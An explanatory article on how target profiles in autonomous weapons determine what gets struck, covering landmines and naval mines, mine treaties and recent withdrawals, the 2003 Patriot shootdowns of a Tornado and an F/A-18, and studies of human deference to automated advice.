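# Target profiles in autonomous weapons and the human authorisation of strikes

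## What a target profile is and what switching the weapon on authorises

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Its sensors measure its surroundings, such as heat or radar signals, and it applies force when the measurements meet a stored set of conditions called the target profile. Landmines, naval mines and the rapid-fire guns that defend warships against incoming missiles all work this way, as do some drones that circle over an area until they detect a radar. Autonomous weapons can use artificial intelligence, but they do not require it.

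Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They have disagreed even about the definition, and an expert group has worked through successive drafts of possible rules, known as the rolling text. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines the weapons in nearly the terms above. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper first published in October 2025, explains that, as a result, users do not choose, and will probably not know, which particular person or object will set off a strike, or precisely when and where. Users make their decisions earlier and in more general terms, and what they decide depends on how the profile works.

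### Sensing, analysis, force

Richard Moyes set out the sequence in a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. A sensor produces data about the outside world, and a machine analyses the data and checks them against the target profile. If they meet the profile's conditions, the weapon applies force at a particular time and place, without a person assessing the data. This can happen only within the area the weapon can cover and while it is active. The sensor, computer and launcher can be on three different vehicles.

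Some governments distinguish "automatic" weapons from "autonomous" ones because they consider automatic weapons more predictable. Moyes accepts that predictability matters but does not use the two labels, because both kinds of weapon run the same sequence.

Moyes finds it more useful to contrast aiming at a place and time with aiming at a type of thing. With a gun, an artillery shell or an ordinary aircraft bomb, a person works out where the target is and directs force at that place and time. The target can be anything, such as a bridge or one particular lorry, because the weapon needs only a location, not a description. These attacks can also go wrong through faulty intelligence or mechanical failure, but someone has judged that the thing at that location is the thing to hit. The user of an autonomous weapon instead specifies a type of target, and the sensor data determine where and when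 the weapon strikes. Moyes took the idea from remarks by the researcher Heather Roff at a meeting of experts in 2016.

Autonomous weapons appeal to armed forces because they can strike objects whose position the forces do not know, or which have yet to enter the area, and can do so faster than a person could react. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) add that a weapon that does not need a constant radio link can operate where the enemy has cut communications.

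### From an idea of a target to a pattern of data

An infrared sensor can measure the heat of an engine, but not whether the engine belongs to an enemy tank. Engineers designing a munition to destroy enemy tanks, for example, might therefore write a condition about heat, perhaps with another about shape, to stand in for the tank. Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), in *Article 36 Podcast episode 2*, describe this as more than one layer of translation. Designers first turn a human concept into a pattern of data, and the weapon in use then compares data from the real world with that pattern. A positive result is thus some distance from what anyone originally had in mind.

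Existing weapons use a few such stand-ins. Many landmines respond to weight, certain anti-armour munitions to heat and shape, and some torpedoes to sound. Missile defences use radar signatures, which designers can combine with speed and direction of travel. A profile can include only what the weapon's sensors can detect. A weapon that has just a pressure plate can distinguish targets only by weight, so mines for vehicles take more weight to set off than mines for people.

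Designers can also produce a profile by training software on example data, instead of writing out explicit conditions. A learned profile of this kind may be able to recognise more complicated things, but Article 36 warns that people may be unable to find out which features trigger recognition, and that the objects that wrongly trigger it may not look like the target to a human.

A match occurs when the weapon classifies something it has sensed as meeting the profile. A false match is a match with something the user did not intend to attack. Let I be the set of intended targets and M the set of things that would match. The weapon works as its user wishes only where the two sets overlap. It treats everything in M the same way, so anything in M that is not also in I would be a false match if the weapon sensed it. The weapon will not attack intended targets that fall outside M.

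The objects that match a target profile are not always the ones the user intends to strike, because what makes something a target depends largely on whose it is and what they are doing with it, and the sensors measure neither. An allied tank gives off the same heat as an enemy tank of the same model. Moyes accepts that a profile based on the sound of individual enemy ships would match few other objects, if any. But he holds that a profile is "always only an approximation of intent", and that the difference becomes clearer as the weapon encounters a greater variety of objects over time.

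How much the gap matters depends on what is in the area. A 2010 legal commentary, edited by Gro Nystuen and Stuart Casey-Maslen and cited by Article 36, discusses SMArt 155 and BONUS, artillery shells whose submunitions respond to the heat and shape of armoured vehicles. According to the commentary, an attack with these shells is more likely to be lawful in a desert area full of military vehicles than in a populated area where military and civilian vehicles mix. The commentary adds that it was not known what analysis, if any, had compared these profiles with the heat and shape of common civilian objects.

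In a hypothetical case, a munition with one warhead responds to any hot vehicle engine, and its search area holds four armoured vehicles and twelve civilian lorries. If each vehicle is equally likely to come under the sensor first, the chance of hitting an armoured vehicle is 4/(4 + 12), or one in four. Without the lorries, the same munition would hit an armoured vehicle if it struck anything. The risk of error also grows with repeated strikes. If each strike carries an independent 5 per cent risk of a false match, the risk of at least one false match in ten strikes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

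### Narrow profiles and broad ones

Tightening the conditions reduces false matches, but it also makes the weapon miss more of its intended targets. If the munition requires a particular shape as well as heat, it will match fewer lorries but also fewer tanks, since a tank with a cold engine or under a net may no longer give the required reading. A very narrow profile may also be useful in only a few situations. A broad profile matches the tank in more of its states but also matches other things, which then have to be protected by strict control over where and when anyone uses the weapon. The right breadth depends partly on the consequences of missing a target. For a ship under missile attack, a miss may mean the loss of the ship, which is a strong reason to prefer a broader profile.

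Another proposal is to add conditions that withhold force, so that a weapon strikes anything with the heat and shape of a military vehicle unless a red cross is visible on it. Article 36 is wary of this because the law presumes that objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas a list of protected signs leaves civilians to identify themselves to a sensor. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings are not always visible. Commanders who trust the safeguard may also use the weapon in places they would otherwise have avoided, which could lead to more attacks. Moyes is less concerned about a naval missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because the setting is comparatively controlled and protected objects appear in few, recognisable ways. Even so, he would not want crews to leave the system running for longer,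 or watch it less closely, because of that feature.

### Four moments and three kinds of authorisation

The life of a strike by an autonomous weapon has four moments, in a fixed order.

1. Designers make the profile. Armed forces may change it between uses.
2. A person activates the weapon. Activation is the human act after which the weapon needs no further human action to strike. It takes place within operating limits, the bounds on the area, duration and number of strikes of that one activation.
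3. Something in the area produces a match.
4. The strike follows.

The time between activation and strike is the interval. It can be very short for a missile defence and very long for a mine.

Authorisation is a person's decision that force may be used, and it can take three forms. A person can authorise a type of target, by approving a weapon that strikes whatever has the radar signature of an incoming missile. They can authorise an activation, by deciding that this weapon may run with this profile in this place for the next hour. Or they can authorise a specific strike, by looking at one object and deciding to attack it. A commander using ordinary artillery makes this last decision directly, but nobody makes it when the weapon is autonomous. Blanchard and Bruun describe autonomous weapons as carrying out general decisions that people made in advance, such as decisions about target types,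 and turning them into particular decisions during the attack. In practice, therefore, whoever activates the weapon permits force against anything in the area that matches the profile, including things nobody had thought of.

Supervision means watching an active weapon with the means to stop it in time. According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, with mines the major exception. But the operator has not necessarily authorised a strike that goes ahead under supervision. The operator may have seen the match with the target profile and let the strike proceed, or may have been distracted, reacted too slowly or lost the link to the weapon. Supervision gives the operator the power to prevent a strike, and how useful that power is depends on the time and information available.

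The same drone can be an autonomous weapon or not, depending on how it is operated. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator watches and can intervene. But Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that when the drone identifies a potential target, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort. A drone operated this way has human authorisation for each strike, or at least for each target or group of targets, so it is not operating as an autonomous weapon.

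### Locked-on weapons and advisory software

Weapons that home in on a target a person has already chosen are not autonomous weapons in this sense. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that can loiter before it attacks, could use their sensors to pursue a target the operator had selected, even after losing their data link. The US Department of Defense classes such weapons as "semi-autonomous", and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives "fire and forget" munitions as an example.

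The American definition also lets the operator select a specific group of targets, which can be hard to distinguish from approving a type of target. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks nearby, it is hard to say that anyone selected them. Unless something ties each tank to the original formation, the approval of a specific target has become the approval of a type within a search area.

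Software that only advises is also outside the definition. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert its operators when a person already marked as a target is at a given place. It applies no force, and people decide whether to attack. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by how an error leads to harm. A mistaken output from advisory software does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, while a false match in an autonomous weapon leads directly to a strike unless something intervenes. Advisory software is still not safe, because people tend to trust automated outputs over their own judgement, and an operator who approves every recommendation adds little to the process.

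### The rules an attack must satisfy

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, has no special rules for autonomous weapons as a class. Three general rules matter most, and the ICRC draws them from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and customary law.

The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives, not against civilians or civilian objects. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

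The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

The rule of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or that the harm would be disproportionate.

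Some objects change legal status more easily than others. A tank or a military radar is a military objective by nature. A civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it does so, but a target profile that fits the lorry then will still fit it after it returns to civilian use.

All three rules require human judgement about particular circumstances, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge before those circumstances exist. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins, and so about when the user must make that judgement. On either view, the user needs to know what will match the target profile, including unintended objects. In Article 36's view, a commander who has destroyed civilian vehicles is not excused by not knowing that they matched the profile.

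Minor and colleagues call a target profile a "bundle of assumptions about the outside world". Whether switching on a weapon was a sound decision depends on whether those assumptions held until the strike. Four questions help to determine this for any given weapon.

- What was the profile? The answer has to cover everything that would match in that place, as well as what the designers had in mind.
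- What were the operating limits? The area and time that count are those in which the weapon could sense and strike, which may be much smaller than its full range and flying time.
- What could change in the interval? Civilians may arrive, a vehicle may change hands, or the military reason for the attack may lapse.
- What could a person still do after activation? Someone may have had the means to stop the weapon, but also needed to learn of the mistake while there was time to use them.

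## Mines: the simplest profile and the longest interval

A pressure mine's target profile has one condition. Weight on the mine compresses a spring, and the mine explodes once the spring has moved far enough. The spring serves as both sensor and analysis, so the mine needs no computer and often no battery. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Mines also stay active longer than any other autonomous weapon.

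### What weighs more than 10 kg

Article 36 uses illustrative load thresholds of 10 kg for an anti-personnel mine and 150 kg for an anti-vehicle mine. Real models vary, and some respond to a pull on a tripwire instead of pressure. At these thresholds, anything heavy enough to set off the anti-vehicle mine would also set off the anti-personnel mine, so the anti-vehicle mine has the narrower profile, although it usually holds far more explosive.

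- More than 10 kg: an enemy soldier on foot, but also a soldier from the side that laid the mine, a medic, a farmer, most children old enough to walk, a sheep, a large dog, a loaded wheelbarrow and any car.
- More than 150 kg: a tank or an army lorry, but also a bus, a tractor, an ambulance, a family car, a loaded cart and quite possibly a cow.

Raising the threshold from 10 kg to 150 kg spares most people on foot but does not protect civilian vehicles. No threshold could distinguish an attacking soldier from a wounded one trying to crawl away, whom the law protects.

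The gap between the two profiles is also smaller than it looks from the figures. A runner's foot can briefly press on the ground with two or three times the runner's weight, so a 75 kg adult who is running may exert a load of 150 kg. Whether the mine then explodes depends on its fuze and how the load is spread across the pressure plate.

Some anti-vehicle mines have fuzes that need much less force. A tilt rod, for example, is a thin upright rod that sets off the mine when pushed over. Designers meant it to catch the underside of a vehicle that straddles the mine, but a person walking through long grass can push it over too. Other anti-vehicle mines use tripwires, which a person can also trigger.

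An anti-handling device explodes the mine if someone lifts or disturbs it, so the profile becomes "more than 150 kg, or disturbed". The people most likely to disturb a mine are those trying to clear it.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty covers only anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". A mine designed for vehicles does not become an anti-personnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device. Governments have disagreed about whether the treaty covers vehicle mines with tilt rods or tripwires. Some hold that this depends on the designer's purpose, while others hold that the ban includes any mine a person can set off by walking normally. The organisation Article 36 points out that the definition does not explain what makes a mine "designed to" explode in this way. The wording starts from the intended target,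 but a mine endangers any passer-by who matches its target profile.

### Mines that sense ships

Older naval mines explode when a hull touches them. An influence mine detects a ship at a distance, usually from the seabed. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, engines and propellers make noise, and a moving hull lowers the water pressure beneath it. Designers can require two or three of these signatures together and set a minimum strength for each. They can also add a counter, so that the mine explodes only after several ships have passed.

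The extra conditions in a mine's target profile are there largely to defeat minesweepers. A sweeper that tows a magnetic cable will not set off a mine that also requires a drop in pressure, which is very hard to imitate. The conditions also narrow the profile, so a small fishing boat may be too quiet or too light to match it. The navy can adjust the profile before laying the mine.

The mine is much worse at distinguishing warships from merchant ships. A loaded tanker displaces more water than most warships and can have a stronger magnetic signature. A mine set for the sound of one class of warship would do better, if someone had recorded that sound and the ships still made it. Otherwise, three conditions mostly separate large ships from small ones, and the user has to keep merchant ships away by other means, such as a published warning.

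### When the interval lasts years

A landmine is the most restricted autonomous weapon by two of the usual operating limits, because it can act only on whatever touches its fuze and can strike only once. Its limit on time is weak, however. Unless the designer has built in a clock or a battery that runs down, a mine stays active until something sets it off, someone clears it or its parts decay, which can take decades.

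While a mine stays armed, the front line moves and the unit that laid it leaves. The unit's maps may be lost or may never have existed. Floods can carry mines into fields that nobody mined. The soldier who armed the mine decided to do so for a particular patch of ground, and nobody is required to make that decision again.

For example, if nine enemy soldiers use a mined path for every civilian during the fighting, the next person to step on a mine there has a 90 per cent probability of being an enemy soldier. After the ceasefire, the soldiers go home and the villagers return. The probability falls to zero, although the mine, its spring and its threshold have not changed. A strike can no longer bring any military advantage, but with more people on the path, it may be more likely than before.

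Land mine casualties in Syria rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024 and large numbers of civilians went home, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report. A Landmine Monitor co-author attributed the rise to people returning; the International Campaign to Ban Landmines publishes the survey annually. Clearance can take decades. Croatia declared itself free of landmines in February 2026, 31 years after its war ended, according to the trade publication Counter-IED Report.

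Landmine Monitor recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured worldwide in 2025. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the British demining charity Mines Advisory Group, reports that this was 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the highest figure since 2020. At least 1,955 of the victims died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). About 84 per cent of the casualties were civilians. Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines in a continuing civil war, had the most casualties of any country, with 1,891.

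The civilian share does not measure the rate of false matches. The survey also counts victims of unexploded shells and cluster munition remnants (Landmine Monitor, *Preliminary Casualty Data*, 2026), and an unexploded shell has no target profile. Armies also tend not to disclose their own losses, which probably raises the civilian share. Even so, civilians would be a minority of the victims only if an enormous number of military casualties had gone unrecorded.

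### Rules that shorten the interval

The first treaty on mines, Hague Convention VIII of 1907, covered those used at sea. It was a response to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, after which drifting mines had gone on sinking civilian vessels. The convention requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it no longer controls it, and an anchored mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.

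Both rules tie the mine's active life to human control, or at least to the place a person chose for it, but neither changes what sets it off. The convention is less strict about anchored mines that stay in place, which may remain live. Governments must do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time, warn shipping of the danger zones as soon as military needs permit once they stop watching the mines, and remove their own mines after the war. The convention mentions only contact mines, but the San Remo Manual of 1994, an unofficial restatement of naval law by a group of experts, applies the same approach to naval mines in general.

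On land, Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, gives armed forces two ways of using hand-laid anti-personnel mines. One is to keep civilians out of the mined area with a marked perimeter, fencing or similar protection, and military personnel to monitor it. The forces must then clear the mines before they abandon the area, unless another state's forces take over responsibility for it. This controls who can reach the mines as long as somebody guards the fence. If enemy action drives the guards away, the protocol excuses the forces from these duties until they regain control of the ground. A retreat can therefore leave the mines with no guards and nobody responsible for them during the interval before they detonate.

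Outside such an area, each mine needs its own time limit. Under the protocol's Technical Annex, no more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs flat, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10 per cent fail to self-destruct, the backup can fail in only 1 per cent of those. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must always meet the same standard.

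In a field of 10,000 mines that just met the standard, up to 1,000 could remain intact after 30 days and up to 10 could still be live after 120. That is much better than 10,000 mines staying live for decades. But the figures are requirements for design and construction, and mines may perform worse after years in storage or in extreme cold. Nobody can tell by looking at an intact mine whether its battery is flat, so a clearance team still has to treat every one as live. For the first 30 days, the mines are also as dangerous as older ones to a child who steps on them.

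The protocol is less strict about anti-vehicle mines. Those scattered from a distance need a self-destruction or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and those laid by hand have no deadline for becoming inactive. The protocol does require the parties to clear or secure all minefields without delay once active hostilities end. Some lawyers also use mine law to argue that an attack begins when the mine is armed, not when someone steps on it.

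### The ban on profiles that people trigger

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines altogether. It also requires each member to clear the mined areas under its control within ten years, though members can ask for extensions. A mine that destroys itself after four hours is as illegal as one that lasts 40 years, because the treaty defines the banned mines by what sets them off.

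The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits a directional mine such as the Claymore when a tripwire fires it, but not when a soldier watches the path and presses a switch, because a person has then authorised that specific strike. The ICRC now proposes a similar ban on every autonomous weapon whose target profile represents people.

In the 1990s the ICRC estimated that anti-personnel mines killed or injured 24,000 people a year. Landmine Monitor's current total is far lower, even though it covers more kinds of explosive. The size of the fall is uncertain because the ICRC figure is an estimate and Landmine Monitor counts recorded cases. Wars that ended for reasons unrelated to the mine ban treaty may also explain part of the fall. But treaty members have destroyed more than 53 million stockpiled mines, which can no longer injure anyone, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Convention President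 on Potential Production and Deployment of AP Mines in Europe*.

### Five countries leave

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined, and the treaty has 162 members.

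All five states cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the landmine ban treaty and has used mines widely in Ukraine. In the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025), the four ministers asked for "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border. Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* reported that they also promised to keep protecting civilians under the law of war.

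Poland has been the most specific about how it would use the mines. Its deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, said in Associated Press' *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* (2026) that the army would keep them in storage and lay them only "when there is a realistic threat of Russian aggression", partly because Poles use the border land every day. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the country would soon be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours. Keeping the mines in storage until then is a real restraint, but it leaves open how long they would stay active once laid. Mining a long border in two days, under threat of invasion, would also make careful mapping and fencing difficult.

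Critics argue that anti-personnel mines have little military value, and that the ban should hold even if they are useful. Tollefsen and Evans, writing from the ICRC's operational side in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*, argue that advances in technology have greatly reduced the mines' military relevance. Zalewski, by contrast, called them one of the most important parts of Poland's border defences. The ICRC argues that governments agreed to give the weapon up whatever its usefulness, and that dropping a rule because an enemy ignores it leads to a downward spiral that harms civilians. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, objected in Scoop's *UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk Gravely Alarmed By Steps To Withdraw* that a treaty written for war means little if governments follow it only in peacetime.

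That objection applies especially to Ukraine, which is at war and still a member. Under the treaty, a country's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is in an armed conflict, so in July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members rejected this at their December meeting, saying that the treaty does not allow suspension. Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention* takes the same view. On that view, any Ukrainian use of anti-personnel mines violates the treaty, and Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine had used them.

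The United States, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, has also loosened its policy. Abramson reports that a directive of 2 December 2025 from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted geographical restrictions and let senior commanders decide where and when to use "non-persistent" mines, which have a limited active life. The treaty prohibits these mines too, but Amended Protocol II permits them if they meet its 30- and 120-day deadlines. The United States and the five countries that left the treaty are all parties to the protocol, so any anti-personnel mines they lay must either meet those deadlines or be inside a guarded and fenced area.

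## Patriot in Iraq in 2003: aircraft that matched a missile profile

Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a control station and launchers for interceptor missiles. Unlike most mines, which nobody watches once they are in the ground, a Patriot battery has a crew monitoring its screens. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases people decided to fire at that particular object because the system had classified it as a missile.

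*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes Patriot's several operating modes. An operator can label each radar track as friendly, unknown or hostile by hand, or leave the labelling to the software. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the software also ranks the threats, but an operator must order each launch. In automatic engagement mode, the system fires at whatever meets its parameters unless someone stops it. Patriot is an autonomous weapon only in this mode, which US Army guidance from 2002 made the default. The software can classify a track the same way in either mode, so a false match looks the same to the crew whether they must approve the shot or can only stop it.

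### One minute over Kuwait

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at almost 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it. Both crew members died instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar emissions, so the crew had reason to think their own radar was the target. They sent the track an electronic query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their rules of engagement allowed this as self-defence.

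### Why a descending jet matched

Patriot's target profile for an anti-radiation missile combined flight behaviour with other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification query. The board called the programmed criteria "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent towards the base. A fast object descending towards a radar may be a missile attacking it or a jet about to land nearby. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

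The board found that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile because of its flight path and because it received no identification reply. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers queries with a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A reply in the encrypted mode, Mode 4, would have prevented both the classification and the shot. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before take-off and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes.

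An identification condition of this kind requires friendly aircraft to prove what they are, and Article 36 objected to relying on a visible red cross for the same reason. A missing signal is good evidence of an enemy only if friendly aircraft nearly always send one, and in Iraq they did not. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war. Many training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

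### What the crew would have needed to know

To overrule the symbol, the crew needed a reason to doubt it, such as knowing that a coalition jet was due on that route, that working aircraft often failed to answer queries, or that the criteria were loose enough to fit a landing aircraft. The battery had little of this information. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The British summary describes this as "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked largely alone, not that it fired by itself. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

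Training made Patriot crews less likely to doubt the system. According to the Ministry of Defence, they were taught to react quickly, engage early and trust it. This crew was fully trained, but its training had concentrated on generic threats, not on those specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. FlightGlobal called the operators "newly trained", which may also be true. The board also found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft. Planners had set return routes without taking the Patriot positions into account, and the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF were misleading.

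US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the aircraft than the British board did. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, a 2004 military news report, gives the command's finding that a transponder failure led the system to misidentify the Tornado and that the crew followed existing procedures. Both points are consistent with the British findings. But a failed transponder would not have produced the symbol unless the flight path had also met the criteria, and the British board found that those procedures were among the causes.

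### Two batteries agree about an F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts what happened next, based on Central Command's summary. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified the air-defence command centre, which also designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the jet, also mistook it for a missile, and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit the battery was protecting. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

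This time the people involved were in contact with one another, which made matters worse. As they exchanged reports, they became "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile. Agreement between two observers is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Two batteries of the same type tracking the same aircraft may well do so, and a command centre relying on their reports is not an independent check. Central Command's summary did not explain how anyone mistook a plane for a faster missile, so the cause of the original error is less clear than in the Tornado's case. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

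### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board attributed much of the trouble to a mismatch between Patriot's design and the war. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and operators had learned to trust the software. The task force accepted that this would be necessary under heavy missile attack. But in 30 days Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 batteries in the field, the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

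The two shootdowns seem very few for the number of sorties flown (about one for every 20,000) but many for the number of enemy missiles engaged (one friendly aircraft lost for every four or five).

How far a crew should trust the missile symbol on its screen depends heavily on the number of real missiles. Suppose the software recognises every enemy missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would produce about four false missile tracks. If there were nine real missiles, nearly a third of the missile tracks would be false. If there were 900, fewer than one in 200 would be. The software would be equally accurate in both wars, but a crew trained for the second would trust it far too much in the first.

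### How much the crew's decision added

According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. They quote one researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one.

That claim is slightly too strong for the Tornado. The Patriot crew could have refused to fire, and a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft. But as far as they knew, waiting would put their own lives at risk if the system was right, and they had almost nothing except its output to judge whether it was. The classification largely settled the decision, although a person made it. More time would have helped mainly by allowing the track to change or the crew to ask someone who knew more. The legal duty to cancel an attack on an unlawful target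 depends on the same conditions, because people can cancel a mistaken attack only if they have some way of noticing the mistake.

Giving human operators a larger role does not remove the risk. Training for the US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships in much the same way as Patriot, encouraged sailors to rely on their own judgement. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian vessels, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending.

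### Testing deference with the clock running

If people simply accept a machine's advice when time is short, experiments should show it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. Each had ten rounds, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After their first answer, they usually received advice from what they were told was an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

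The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and the civilians in 18.2 per cent, so both groups usually kept their own answers even with seconds to decide. The researchers think military training may explain the difference but cannot prove it. Across human and AI advice combined, the cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way.

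These results are more encouraging than the events of 2003, but the participants had an easier task. Most importantly, they formed their own view from a picture before they heard the advice, whereas the Patriot crew had no picture and started with the machine's label. No lives depended on the participants' answers either. Because every round had a time limit, the experiment cannot show how much difference the time pressure made.

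People seem to defer more to a machine when they cannot check its answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants in a simulation had to tell enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty. They reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random. Together, the two studies suggest that a human check is most useful when the person has their own evidence, and a few seconds may be enough to use it.

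### When there is no time to ask

In some attacks, even a few seconds' delay is too long. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds, and several may arrive at once. A crew that had to identify each missile and approve each shot might lose the ship.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun built for this situation. The US Navy has used it since 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. Once activated, it searches for, evaluates and tracks threats, fires at them, and assesses whether it has destroyed them, all without further operator input. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that armed forces have used such systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft, which are military objectives by nature, in places where civilians are mostly absent.

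In *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), the ICRC accepted that such weapons may be predictable enough for their operators to remain responsible for the results. It was referring to a stationary system that does one job against a narrow range of objects, in uncluttered surroundings and for a limited time, and that people can deactivate.

Patriot's record against missiles also supports the case for speed. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements in Iraq as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. In June 2025, Iran fired 19 missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. Janes reported a Qatari general's account that air defences stopped all but one. The base had been largely evacuated, and U.S. Central Command's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile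 Attack* (2025) reported no American or Qatari casualties. Both results show why commanders want a system that can react at once, though neither shows which mode the crews were using.

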